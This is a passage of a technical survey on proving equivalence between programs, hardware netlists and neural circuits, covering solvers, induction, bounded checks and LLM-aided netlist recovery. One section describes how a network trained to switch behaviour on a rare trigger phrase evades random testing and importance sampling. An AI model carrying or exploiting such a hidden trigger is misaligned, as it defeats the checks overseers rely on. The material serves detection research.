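| … and "No diff" | 50.2% | 62.7% |
| … and "Partial no diff" | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| … and a confirmed difference | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| … and the comparison timed out | 28.1% | 14.4% |
| … and other outcomes | 1.8% | 2.8% |

SymDec distinguishes completed searches from timeouts and partial searches, which would all look equally good under a single verdict of "no difference found". Even a "No diff" verdict applies only within SymDec's model, which limits buffer sizes and leaves out files, global state and concurrent programs.

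Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, got a similar figure from a larger sample. Among 12,133 decompiled functions that passed all the tests supplied with them, fuzzing exposed differences in 4.9%. About three quarters of the functions that differed gave a different result without crashing.

### A counting program with a perfect score

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed a restricted kind of transformer that a fixed procedure can convert into Python code after training. Each attention head must read named variables and follow an explicit matching rule, so its behavior can be written as code. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained such networks on small tasks and checked the resulting programs.

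In one task, the input is a list of one to seven symbols, each from 0 to 5, and the answer gives, at each position, the number of times that symbol occurs in the list. For 1, 5, 1, 2, the right answer is 2, 1, 2, 1. One program got every list in its sampled test set right, but a solver then found a list that the program got wrong. For seven copies of 4, the program returned 6 at every position instead of 7.

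The code shows why the model cannot answer seven. One attention head marks and counts every position that holds a 4, correctly getting seven. A last step then scores each possible answer and picks the highest, but the possible answers run only from one to six because no training example had needed a seven.

There are 6 + 6² + … + 6⁷ = 335,922 possible lists, few enough to try them all. Lee and colleagues tested every list on a separate model of the same configuration, and the model failed on 42. The failures were all six lists with seven copies of one symbol, and 36 of the 216 lists in which some symbol occurs exactly six times. The missing label cannot explain those 36, because six was an available answer.

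Suppose a tester draws 2,000 lists from the 335,922, each equally likely. (Lee and colleagues used 2,000 test cases for some of their other tasks.) The chance of missing all 42 failures is

$$\left(1 - \frac{42}{335{,}922}\right)^{2000} \approx 0.78$$

About 78% of test sets of 2,000 randomly drawn lists would give the faulty model a perfect score. Catching at least one failure with 95% probability would take about 24,000 draws. This is consistent with the 3/n rule, by which 2,000 passes with no failures rule out only failure rates above 0.15%, or roughly 500 failing lists.

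Real test samples are not usually uniform, which can make a test more or less likely to include a particular kind of list. Many generators pick a length first and then fill in the symbols. With seven equally likely lengths, a list of seven identical symbols appears about once in 327,000 draws, compared with once in 56,000 when all lists are equally likely. A generator that favours repeated symbols would produce one almost immediately. Lee and colleagues built such a generator for retraining, and the five models they trained with it got all 335,922 lists right.

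The same problem appeared in sorting as in the counting task. A sorting program that scored perfectly on sampled inputs turned six copies of 3 into 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. After many attempts to improve the training data, only one of the five sorting models trained with the best recipe passed a check of every input.

On a domain this small, testing every input can be easier than using a solver. For a related counting task, the solver took about 100 minutes to check one input length and had not finished the next length after eight hours. Running the program on all 279,936 inputs of that second length completed the check. Language models have too many possible inputs for this approach. GPT-2 Small's vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten pieces.

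### Comparing with the task or with the network

The program fails at the task when it returns six for seven copies of 4, but it may still describe the network accurately on that input, because the network may also return six. If the network does, a tidier program that returned seven would be a less accurate description of it, even though the count would be correct.

It also matters which version of the network the program is compared with. During training, these transformers use soft choices, so a head can blend several variables instead of reading one. The conversion to Python makes every choice definite. Friedman and colleagues describe the Python program as functionally identical to the network, but this refers to the network with definite choices. Lee and colleagues tested the soft network and the extracted program separately on an addition task. Partway through training, the soft network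 got 90.50% of sums right, while the program extracted from the same weights got 14.16%, so the two must disagree on most sums.

Researchers who study neural circuits face the same ambiguity, and a high score can hide it. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used one test set of 26,000 prompts like the earlier example, in which GPT-2 Small has to name Mary instead of John. The model chose the wrong name on 225 of them. A one-line program that always returns the name occurring once would therefore agree with GPT-2 Small on 99.1% of the prompts, even though it captures nothing about how the model works.

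Zhang and colleagues therefore scored agreement separately on the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong. Under mean ablation, the neural circuits they tested for this task matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Any method that works gives the right answer, so agreement on errors is better evidence that a circuit uses the same method as the model.

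One objection is that errors tend to occur when the network's top answers are nearly tied, so a small disturbance from the ablation could change its choice. Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, and the gap remained for these sentences, though it shrank on some other tasks. One neural circuit for a programming task matched the full network slightly better on errors than on correct answers. For the name task, they also restored some of the attention heads that the best-known neural circuit leaves out, each at particular positions in the sentence. The circuit's agreement with the full network rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on errors and fell by 0.4 percentage points on correct answers. The original circuit evidently omitted parts of the network that affect the network's choice.

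### Coverage

Programmers often judge a test set by its coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during the tests. In Hu and colleagues' study, the ten supplied tests covered 82% of lines and 75% of branches on average. Inputs from symbolic execution covered 96% of lines and 93% of branches.

High test coverage is only weak evidence that code is correct, though low coverage is a clear warning. Liu, Raff and Micinski illustrate both points with a function called decode6, which converts an index into a position on a grid. It fills the grid in bands six columns wide, except for a narrower last band. None of the ten supplied tests reaches that last band, and two language-model decompilers produced incorrect versions that passed all ten.

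One version, from SK2Decompile, uses a single variable for both the normal width and the width of the last band. For index 100 on a grid 16 wide and 8 high, the correct position is column 12, row 6, but this version returns column 8, row −2. The index, width and height are all within the range of values in the supplied tests, 0 to 124. A coverage report would have shown the untested branch.

The other version, from LLM4Decompile, replaces a division in one condition with a multiplication. The two are equivalent until the product no longer fits into 64 bits, so the error appears only for enormous grids. Tests with small numbers could cover every line and branch and still miss the error.

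Coverage in this sense is close to meaningless for a neural network, because a standard transformer sends every input through the same layers, so a single sentence runs all of them. A researcher can instead test each case that the mechanism claim distinguishes. For the counting program, a table of test results by count would have had an empty row for seven. One test per row would still be too few, since the faulty model was right on 180 of the 216 lists with six copies.

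### Searching for failures and rare triggers

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the rare failures that an average faithfulness score hides. It paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others, which supplied the replacement signals, and computed the KL divergence between the outputs of the network and the neural circuit for all million pairs. For the name task, the average was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved giving someone a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the network outside the neural circuit become active when the gift is romantic. A neural circuit for comparing years did much better, and its top answer matched the network's even in its ten worst cases.

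They also extended the statistics from pass or fail to degrees of disagreement. By their formula, 1,049 independent samples are enough to put a fairly tight upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the disagreement for all but the worst 1% of inputs, and the disagreement for that 1% remains unbounded.

Passing tests can leave a rare trigger undetected. A network might follow one mechanism on almost all inputs and another when a certain phrase or combination of circumstances appears, either because somebody trained it to or by accident. If the trigger occurs in one input in a billion, a random test set needs about three billion inputs for a 95% chance of including it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and points out that such events become almost certain when enough people use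 a model.

Better sampling helps with some of these. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) found that, on small transformers, importance sampling beat both plain sampling and a method that extrapolates from the network's usual activations. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make a given rare output more likely, samples more of them, and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. But the search needs signs that it is getting closer, and there are none if the behaviour changes only when a whole trigger phrase is present, as with a password.

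How strongly a failed search supports a description depends on how much more often the search would find a counterexample if the description were wrong than if it were right. Kaur (2026) makes this argument about safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and it also applies to tests of equivalence. Suppose a search finds a counterexample for 90% of wrong descriptions and, because it confirms each one by running it, never for a right one. A clean result then cuts the odds that the description is wrong by 90%. Ten random tests of a description that is wrong on 1% of inputs would catch the error only about 10% of the time, so passing them cuts the odds by only about 10%. Testers can estimate a search's success rate by planting errors in a description and counting how many it finds, although planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

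### A fair test report

For a mechanism claim, a reader can judge a test result if the report gives:

- the reference, meaning the task or the network, and which version of the network
- the domain, the way the testers drew inputs from it, and whether anyone had used those inputs to build the description
- the observables and the tolerance
- the number of tests and failures, with the 3/n bound if there were no failures and its assumptions hold
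- the worst cases as well as the average, and agreement on the network's errors as a separate figure
- the cases that the claim distinguishes, with the number of tests for each
- the method and budget of any search for counterexamples, whether it finished, and how many planted errors it found.

Even an ideal report of this kind can leave the mechanism undetermined. Lee and colleagues' retrained counting models got all 335,922 lists right, so the claim that such a model counts the copies of a symbol and returns the count would pass every possible test on that domain. They traced how one model answers for seven copies of 4. The model does count to seven, but that count alone adds more to the score for six than to the score for seven. The model also sums the counts at all seven positions to get 49, and this second number makes it choose seven. A model that simply returned its count would give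 the same answers on every list, so tests on those lists can't distinguish the two.

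## How is a recovered hardware design proved to match its gates?

Hardware designs usually have too many possible inputs to test them all, but engineers routinely prove that two designs agree on every input. For instance, they do this to confirm that the gates from a synthesis tool compute what the RTL describes. A reverse engineer can run the same check on a netlist and the RTL recovered from it.

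### From a chip to unnamed gates

Manufacturers build digital chips from standard cells, small ready-made layouts that each implement a gate or a flip-flop (a one-bit memory). According to Fyrbiak and colleagues, an analyst has to identify each kind of cell by hand once, and software can then find the other copies in the microscope images. Tracing the wires between the cells gives the netlist.

Karadağ and colleagues describe how dust can hide parts of the chip, etching can eat through a layer, and software can confuse thin wires that run close together. Recovering a perfect netlist takes several copies of the same chip, because a mistake in preparing one can't be undone. Most of the published work they surveyed deals with old chips, made with processes from 1999 to 2010.

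Some analysts don't need a microscope. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that loads its logic from a configuration file each time it starts, so an analyst can decode that file. A factory that makes chips for other companies already has their layouts. Researchers who only want to study the later steps can run a synthesis tool on a known design to get a netlist without extraction errors.

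### Words, registers and state machines

A netlist contains single bits and no numbers. An eight-bit register in the designer's code becomes eight flip-flops in the netlist, with nothing to show that they belong together.

Analysts group flip-flops into registers by looking for regularities. The flip-flops of one register usually share a control signal that tells them when to store a new value, and they usually connect to the same neighbouring registers. The gates around each bit also tend to look alike, because most operations treat every bit of a word in the same way. Arithmetic can also reveal the order of the bits. In an addition, carries let each input bit affect higher bits of the sum, so the lower input bits can affect more of the result.

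Arithmetic is easiest to find in FPGAs, where additions, subtractions and comparisons run through special blocks that pass a carry from one bit to the next. Narayanan, Nathamuni Venkatesan and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists*, followed these chains of blocks, worked out the logic feeding each one and looked it up in a library of known operations. Together with methods for finding other kinds of module, this accounted for 34% to 100% of a netlist's elements, depending on the design.

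A *state machine* is the part of a design that steps through stages such as waiting, receiving and finished. Its next state depends on its present one, so its flip-flops feed back into themselves. Wallat, Albartus and colleagues searched the wiring for such loops in *Highway to HAL* (2019). They used the logic in a loop to work out every state the machine could reach, then drew a graph of the steps between them. The computation grows quickly with the number of flip-flops, so this works only for fairly small machines. Karadağ and colleagues add that in many real designs, feedback joins control and data into one large loop, which makes the state machine hard to separate.

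A state graph can reveal behaviour that tests would miss. Some designers protect a chip with an extra state machine that blocks normal operation until the user enters a secret sequence of inputs. Wallat and colleagues read the secret sequence from the graph. Efe and colleagues later gave netlists with such locks to Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic language model, which found a working sequence in 52 of 60 replies. On most of these netlists, a random sequence had at most a 1 in 254 chance of working.

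All these methods rely on design conventions that a particular chip may not follow, so their results are guesses that still need checking.

### Comparing two designs on every input

The standard check for logic without memory has four steps:

1. Connect both designs to the same inputs.
2. XOR each pair of corresponding outputs. The result is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match.
3. OR these results together into a single bit, which is 1 if any output differs.
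4. Ask a solver for an input that makes this bit 1.

Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping*, use the engineers' name for the combined design, a *miter*. If the first design has outputs $f_1, f_2, \dots$ and the second has outputs $g_1, g_2, \dots$, the solver's question is

$$\exists x:\ \big(f_1(x) \oplus g_1(x)\big) \lor \big(f_2(x) \oplus g_2(x)\big) \lor \dots = 1$$

where $\oplus$ is XOR and $\lor$ is OR. Any $x$ the solver finds is a counterexample. If it proves that there is none, the designs are equivalent on every input.

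Suppose a netlist computes y = NOT((a AND b) OR (NOT a AND NOT b)). One engineer recovers this as a XOR b, and another as a OR b.

| a | b | Netlist | a XOR b | a OR b | Netlist XOR (a XOR b) | Netlist XOR (a OR b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The formula a OR b fails only when a = 1 and b = 1, so a tester who tried only the other three inputs would have wrongly accepted it.

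A solver can compare two formulas without filling in the table. It assumes that their outputs differ and works out which inputs would make that true. For a OR b, it might first try a = 0. Both formulas then reduce to b, so they can't differ, and a must be 1. That makes a OR b equal to 1, so the netlist would have to output 0, which it does when b is 1. For a XOR b, both formulas reduce to b when a is 0 and to NOT b when a is 1, so no input makes them differ, which proves that a XOR b matches the netlist.

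This kind of reasoning matters more as designs grow. One netlist in the *RTLREX* experiments has 830 input bits, so its table would have about 10²⁵⁰ rows.

Some logic is still hard for solvers. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a solver can sometimes determine the output from one input. It always needs both inputs for an XOR gate, and arithmetic and encryption contain long chains of XORs. Solvers also run faster when the two designs contain internal signals that always match, because they can merge each matching pair, but synthesis tools destroy many of these matches when they rearrange the logic. Zhu and colleagues regrouped the gates of both designs before calling the solver, so that corresponding parts lined up and XORs were easier to identify. This brought a 66% to 92% improvement, depending on the solver, in a running-time score that penalises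 unsolved problems.

These difficulties have been observed with particular solvers, and nobody has proved them unavoidable. Many computer scientists assumed that problems of this type need exponential time, until Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and a parallel result from OpenAI refuted that conjecture. The refutation hasn't made hardware checks faster. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

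### When the solver runs out of time

If a solver reaches its time limit without finding a counterexample, the designs may still differ. *RTLREX* criticises the published version of WolFEx, an earlier recovery tool, for reporting success in this situation. In the small example above, such a tool would have accepted a OR b if its solver had run out of time after trying only a = 0.

In the RTLREX system, a language model directs specialised hardware tools. RTLREX returns one of three verdicts: equivalent, not equivalent or unknown. When a direct comparison is inconclusive, the system tries to split the proof into easier ones.

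The netlist with 830 input bits, for example, adds up 13 products, and multiplication is especially hard for solvers. RTLREX built an intermediate netlist that kept most of the original gates but did the final addition in a more regular way. A solver could prove this version equivalent to the original because the two shared so many gates. An algebraic proof then showed that the intermediate netlist was equivalent to the recovered RTL.

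The algebra treats bits as the numbers 0 and 1, so that a AND b becomes ab and a XOR b becomes a + b − 2ab. A half adder, which adds two bits, outputs the sum bit s = a XOR b and the carry bit c = a AND b, which is worth 2. The value of its output is therefore

$$s + 2c = (a + b - 2ab) + 2ab = a + b$$

The unwanted terms cancel, so the solver has nothing to search for. RTLREX recovered RTL for all 30 netlists in its main test set and proved that it matched the gates.

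It can also prove that a particular group of wires inside the netlist always carries, say, the product of two inputs, and then use this fact to simplify the rest of the comparison. This proof is closer to a mechanism claim than a proof about outputs alone is, because it rules out the netlist reaching the right answer without forming the product on those wires.

### Adding memory

The output of a design with memory can depend on every input since its last reset. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (Seufert and Scholl, 2026) defines two such designs as equivalent if, starting from their initial states, their outputs match for every sequence of inputs. The sequences can be any length, so a solver can't check them one at a time.

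Engineers use induction instead, as Faultless does for loops. They try to prove that the designs agree at reset and that if they agree in one clock cycle, they also agree in the next.

Suppose a netlist has two flip-flops, p and q, which start at 1 and 0 and swap values every cycle. Its output, p, alternates between 1 and 0. The recovered RTL outputs a single flip-flop, r, which starts at 1 and flips every cycle. The two designs are equivalent, but the obvious induction fails because outputs that agree in one cycle don't have to agree in the next. If p, q and r were all 1, which never happens, the outputs would agree, but in the next cycle p would still be 1 and r would be 0.

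That state can never occur, because p and q start out different and swapping keeps them different. But the solver checks every state in which the outputs agree, including states that the design can't reach from reset.

The engineer can help by proving a stronger statement, that p equals r and q is the opposite of p. This is true at reset. If it is true in one cycle, then in the next cycle p takes the old value of q, which is the opposite of p's old value. Since r also flips, p and r stay equal. Meanwhile q takes the old value of p, which is the opposite of p's new value. The statement is therefore true in every cycle, and it implies that the outputs always match.

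A statement that works in this way is an *inductive invariant*. In general it has to meet three conditions:

$$\text{Init}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \text{Inv}(\sigma)$$

$$\text{Inv}(\sigma) \land \text{Step}(\sigma, x, \sigma') \Rightarrow \text{Inv}(\sigma')$$

$$\text{Inv}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \text{the outputs match for every input}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the combined state of the two designs, and $\text{Step}(\sigma,x,\sigma')$ means that input $x$ takes them from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$. The invariant must hold at reset, continue to hold after every clock cycle, and guarantee that the two designs' outputs match.

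Another way to handle unreachable states is *k-induction*. The solver first checks that the designs agree for the first k cycles after reset, which alone would prove only bounded equivalence. It then checks that any k cycles of agreement in a row are always followed by another. Two cycles are enough for the swapping flip-flops, because the unreachable state with three 1s leads to a disagreement in the next cycle and so can't begin two cycles of agreement.

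YosysHQ's *Unexpected behaviour FAQs* for its verification tool explain that a failure in the first k cycles is a real error, but a failure in the induction step only means that the tool couldn't complete the proof. The example it prints for an induction failure may start from a state that the design can't reach.

A good invariant can be hard to find, but checking one only requires verifying the three conditions. Seufert and Scholl's tool simulates both designs, identifies signals that may always correspond, and uses them to search for an invariant. It then outputs the invariant as a certificate, which a separate program checks, so the complicated search doesn't have to be trusted.

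### Splitting a netlist among language models

In November 2026, Efe and colleagues used these checks to control language models. Their system, LOCA, receives a netlist in which all names, including those of the inputs and outputs, are meaningless. It has to write readable RTL without access to the designer's version.

LOCA first divides the netlist into *logic cones*. A flip-flop's cone contains all the gates that determine its next value, back to the inputs and flip-flops that feed them. LOCA groups related flip-flops, such as the bits of one register, and gives each group's cone to a separate model, which receives no other part of the netlist.

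A formal checker then compares each rewritten cone with the original gates. It normally treats the stored values that the cone reads as free inputs, so the cone has no memory and the XOR check is enough. Some rewrites, such as the single flip-flop that replaced p and q, are correct only in reachable states, so LOCA uses a proof over clock cycles for these. If the check fails, the model receives a counterexample and can retry up to twice. After that, LOCA keeps the original gates, so a failed rewrite leaves the result harder to read but still correct.

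Next, further model calls merge the pieces and remove duplicated logic. LOCA discards a change if it can't prove the new version equivalent to the previous one. At the end, it proves the finished RTL equivalent to the original netlist, which means that after one reset cycle, their outputs match in every later cycle, whatever the inputs and even if more resets occur. The two final proofs of a run took a median of 2 seconds in total, and at most 251 seconds.

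The proofs for single cones give more evidence about organisation than the final proof does. A proved cone computes the same next value for the same flip-flops as the netlist. The merging steps may then change the registers, and the final proof requires only that the outputs match.

Efe and colleagues tested 21 model-design pairs, using Haiku, the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol. A recovery counted only if it passed the proof and was much more compact than the netlist. LOCA succeeded at least once on 17 of the 21 pairs, compared with 6 when the model was given the whole netlist. LOCA succeeded in 74% of individual runs, and the standard whole-netlist prompt succeeded in 5% of replies.

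The gap was smaller on five designs that the researchers had held back while developing LOCA:

| Model | LOCA | Whole netlist |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 20 of 25 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Sonnet | 13 of 15 (87%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 14 of 15 (93%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

A LOCA run makes many model calls, while a whole-netlist reply takes only one, so the extra calls could explain part of the gap. To test this, Haiku was given the whole netlist, the same checker and a budget equal to the median cost of a LOCA run. It succeeded in 3 of 21 sessions on seven designs, compared with 62 of 70 LOCA runs on the same designs.

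The location of the cuts also mattered. In 12 runs, the researchers divided two of the designs with standard graph-splitting methods, which can cut through a register or an operation. Every run produced RTL that passed the proof, but none of it was compact enough to count.

The largest design LOCA recovered had 4,909 gates, and it succeeded on that design in one of four runs. An earlier version recovered a 20,794-gate processor, which the researchers left out of the main count. These designs are small compared with modern chips, which contain hundreds of thousands to billions of transistors.

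To check the proofs, the researchers tried to prove 152 of LOCA's recoveries again with k-induction and another method that produces invariants. This second check confirmed 147 and ran out of time on the other five. By RTLREX's standard, the second check's result for those five is unknown, though the main checker had proved them. The agreement is good evidence against a bug in either proof engine, but weaker evidence against a mistake in reading the design files, because both checks use the open-source tool Yosys to read them. LOCA partly addresses this weakness by also running the recovered RTL in a standard simulator and comparing it with the netlist.

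### Compression as a second requirement

A plain copy of the gates would pass the proof, so a recovery also needs an R above 60%, where R is the share of the netlist's Boolean operators that the recovery removes. Replacing NOT((a AND b) OR (NOT a AND NOT b)), which has six operators, with a XOR b, which has one, gives an R of 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The wrong answer, a OR b, also scores 83%, so the proof is still needed.

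The measure also depends on how the engineer writes the answer. For single bits, "a is not equal to b" means the same as "a XOR b" and tells a reader no more, but it scores 100% because the comparison doesn't count as a Boolean operator.

To guard against such effects, Efe and colleagues chose the 60% threshold before the main runs and did not show it to the models. LOCA also stayed ahead at every threshold from 30% to 80%. When they counted all operators, including comparisons and arithmetic, LOCA succeeded on 17 pairs and whole-netlist prompting on 8.

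RTLREX adds a review of the recovered code because lower cost alone doesn't show that a tool has recovered a high-level description. In a separate test on 100 complete tables of inputs and outputs, all 100 recoveries passed the equivalence check, but 20 failed the review because they were still written bit by bit.

Efe and colleagues tested whether compression makes a design easier to understand by asking Haiku 19 questions about the behaviour of one small design, b09. They used 42 versions, all proved equivalent, ranging from the bare netlist to the designer's RTL. Haiku answered 44% of the questions correctly for versions with R below 20%, and 82% to 87% for those with R of 40% or more. It scored 79% for the designer's RTL.

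This supports the idea that compression helps up to a point, and suggests that 60% is a fairly strict threshold for this design. But the test used only one design and one language model, with no human readers. Its questions were about behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a description matches the chip's mechanism.

A second experiment asked Haiku to make small changes to two other designs. It succeeded in all 10 attempts starting from recovered RTL and in 7 of 10 starting from the netlist. This is weak evidence because there were so few attempts. If both versions were equally easy to edit, all three failures would fall on the netlist side about one time in ten.

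### Proofs about misread gates

An equivalence proof assumes that the function of every gate has been identified correctly. Some manufacturers try to exploit this assumption by disguising their cells, so that an AND gate looks like something else to an analyst.

Suppose the analyst in the small example mistook every AND for an OR and every OR for an AND. The formula becomes NOT((a OR b) AND (NOT a OR NOT b)), which is 1 when a and b are equal, the opposite of what the chip computes. A solver would still prove that "a equals b" matches the misread netlist, and that description is as short as the correct one, "a is not equal to b", so neither the proof nor the compression score would reveal the mistake.

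Efe and colleagues tried this on b01, a 43-gate design that compares two streams of bits. They gave each type of cell a false label and called any guess about the true functions a *reading*. Even an attacker who knew how the defender had rearranged the gates, and who used random simulation to discard unsuitable readings, would have 379 left.

An attacker couldn't have relied on compactness to pick the right reading. The true reading did give the most compact RTL when the researchers compared it with eight of the alternatives, as one might expect given that designers prefer simple designs. But its lead was about as large as the difference between repeated runs on the same reading, and Sonnet also wrote compact RTL for some of the wrong readings. An attacker with a working chip could compare its outputs with each reading's predictions, but the experiment assumed that no working chip was available.

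A mistake in extracting a netlist has the same effect as a disguise. If the analyst traces a wire to the wrong gate, the proof shows only that the RTL matches the incorrect netlist.

Researchers can see what each multiplication in a neural network does, but they have to decide what the activations stand for. Someone might prove that a short program matches an attention head, assuming that one direction in the head's activations means "this name has appeared before". The proof would depend on that assumption just as LOCA's proofs depend on the labels of the gates, and the program's shortness would be only weak evidence for the assumption. Unlike the attacker in the experiment, though, researchers have the working network, so they can run it on sentences with and without repeated names to see whether the activation behaves as the label predicts.

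## What does bounded equivalence guarantee, and can a neural circuit have it?

A proof that two hardware designs agree in every clock cycle depends on an invariant, and engineers can't always find one. They can often prove *bounded equivalence* instead, equivalence up to a stated limit such as a number of loop passes or clock cycles. In 2026, researchers obtained similar proofs for neural circuits, with a region of inputs as the limit.

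### Why no procedure can settle every case

Program equivalence is *undecidable*, meaning no procedure gives the right answer for every pair of programs. Dramko and colleagues trace the difficulty to repetition, through loops or functions that call themselves.

No procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. For any program P that needs no input, we can build two functions. A(n) always returns 0. B(n) runs P for n steps, then returns 1 if P has finished and 0 if it hasn't. A and B are equivalent exactly when P never finishes. Deciding whether they are equivalent would therefore determine whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

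Limiting n removes the problem. Checking that A and B agree for every n up to 1,000 only requires running P for 1,000 steps. The check would miss a program that finishes at step 1,001.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check all their possible states, but even a kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² of them. Undecidability also doesn't rule out proofs about particular pairs of programs. Some tools, such as Faultless, match the passes of one loop with those of another. Others use hints from an engineer, a recorded run or the compiler, or heuristics suited to the programs. Limiting the number of passes is the simplest approach, because it requires no insight into the loop.

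### Unrolling loops in Alive2

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a checker of the same name for LLVM, a widely used compiler system. LLVM translates source code into an intermediate representation and then rewrites it many times to make the program faster. The checker compares a function before and after such a rewrite.

A checker *unrolls* a loop up to a bound by replacing it with that many copies of its body, each of which runs only if the loop would have continued. It ignores executions that need more passes. The result has no loops, so a solver can compare the two functions as ordinary formulas.

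Suppose a function adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and a rewritten version returns n × (n + 1) / 2. Both do all their arithmetic in 8 bits, where 255 + 1 gives 0.

| n | Loop passes | Loop version | Formula version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 15 | 15 | 120 | 120 |
| 16 | 16 | 136 | 8 |

For n = 16, the product is 272, which wraps around to 16, and half of that is 8. A checker that unrolls the loop 15 times correctly finds no difference. With one more pass, it finds the counterexample.

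With wider arithmetic, the same mistake first appears at a larger n. The two versions first differ at n = 256 in 16 bits and at n = 65,536 in 32 bits, where exposing the difference would require 65,536 copies of the loop body. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dilemma, since a low bound misses errors in later passes through the loop and a high bound makes the formulas too hard for the solver.

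Alive2 can therefore approve a rewrite that changes what a program does. But its designers aimed for no false alarms, so a reported counterexample is strong evidence of an error. Lopes and colleagues ran it on LLVM's test suite and reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which LLVM's developers had fixed by the time the paper appeared.

Some of the bugs came from disagreements about what the code meant. LLVM's reference manual was vague about how the "select" instruction treats invalid values. The manual allowed at least five readings, and Alive2 showed that different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. A bound on loop iterations is useful only once everyone agrees on what one iteration does.

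Alive2 checks *refinement*, a one-way form of equivalence. The rewritten function must return the same result as the original whenever the original has a definite result. If the original divides by zero, LLVM's rules allow anything to happen, so the rewritten function may do anything too.

Some loops can be proved equivalent without a bound. Liao and colleagues built Trivet, which uses a language model to write the difficult parts of a proof and Lean, a proof-checking program, to verify the whole. They tested it on 74 correct and 74 incorrect rewrites. Trivet proved all the correct ones and refuted 73 of the incorrect ones. It succeeded on 27 of the 28 rewrites with loops, though these came from a restricted class. It can also prove a rewrite for every width of arithmetic at once, while Alive2 has to check each width separately.

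### The first k clock cycles

Hardware engineers use the same idea in *bounded model checking*. They make k copies of the combined design, one for each clock cycle, and connect the flip-flops' new values in each copy to the next copy. A solver then looks for inputs that make the outputs differ in any of these cycles:

$$\exists\, \sigma_0, x_0, \sigma_1, x_1, \dots:\quad \text{Init}(\sigma_0) \land \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-2} \text{Step}(\sigma_i, x_i, \sigma_{i+1}) \land \bigvee_{i=0}^{k-1} \text{the outputs differ in cycle } i$$

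Here $\sigma_i$ is the combined state of the two designs in cycle $i$, and $x_i$ is the input. If the solver proves that no such sequence exists, the designs agree for the first $k$ cycles after reset.

Suppose a netlist contains a counter that raises an alarm after 200 cycles, and the recovered RTL leaves out the alarm. A check of the first 100 cycles passes, but a check of the first 300 finds the difference.

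Checking k cycles can give a full proof if k is large enough, unlike checking up to a loop bound chosen for convenience. Two designs with m flip-flops between them have at most 2ᵐ combined states. If they can ever disagree, some path to a disagreement visits no state twice, so they can disagree within the first 2ᵐ cycles. The earlier example has three flip-flops, two that swap and one that flips, so eight cycles are enough. With 40 flip-flops, the bound is over a trillion cycles, which is why engineers turn to induction.

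### From a number of steps to a region of inputs

An ordinary transformer has no loop within a single pass, so undecidability does not prevent a comparison of two networks on one pass, although a chatbot does run in a loop when it writes a reply word by word. The difficulty is that there are too many possible inputs to check one by one. An image network, for instance, takes a long list of pixel values, each of which can vary almost continuously, so the useful way to bound the comparison is to limit it to a region of inputs.

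Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define bounded equivalence for neural circuits in this way. They choose some inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and require the neural circuit to match the network on everything within a distance $\epsilon$ of any of them:

$$\forall z \in \bigcup_{j=1}^{k} B_\epsilon(x_j):\quad \lVert f_C(z \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

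Here $f_G$ is the whole network, and $f_C$ is the neural circuit with every signal outside it fixed at the values in $\alpha$, such as zeros. $B_\epsilon(x_j)$ is the region within distance $\epsilon$ of $x_j$. If distance means the largest change to any pixel, this region contains every image whose pixels each differ from the corresponding pixel of $x_j$ by at most $\epsilon$. The tolerance is now $\delta$, since $\epsilon$ is the size of the region.

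A very small network shows how the bound works. It takes one number x and computes

$$G(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the neural circuit keeps the first term and replaces the second with zero, so that C(x) = ReLU(x). The chosen input is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.1.

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, x lies between 0 and 1, so x − 1 is never positive and the missing term is always 0. The neural circuit therefore matches the network exactly throughout the region. With $\epsilon = 0.6$, the region includes x = 1.1, where the network gives 1.4 and the neural circuit gives 1.1. The difference of 0.3 exceeds the tolerance, so x = 1.1 is a counterexample, as n = 16 was for the loop.

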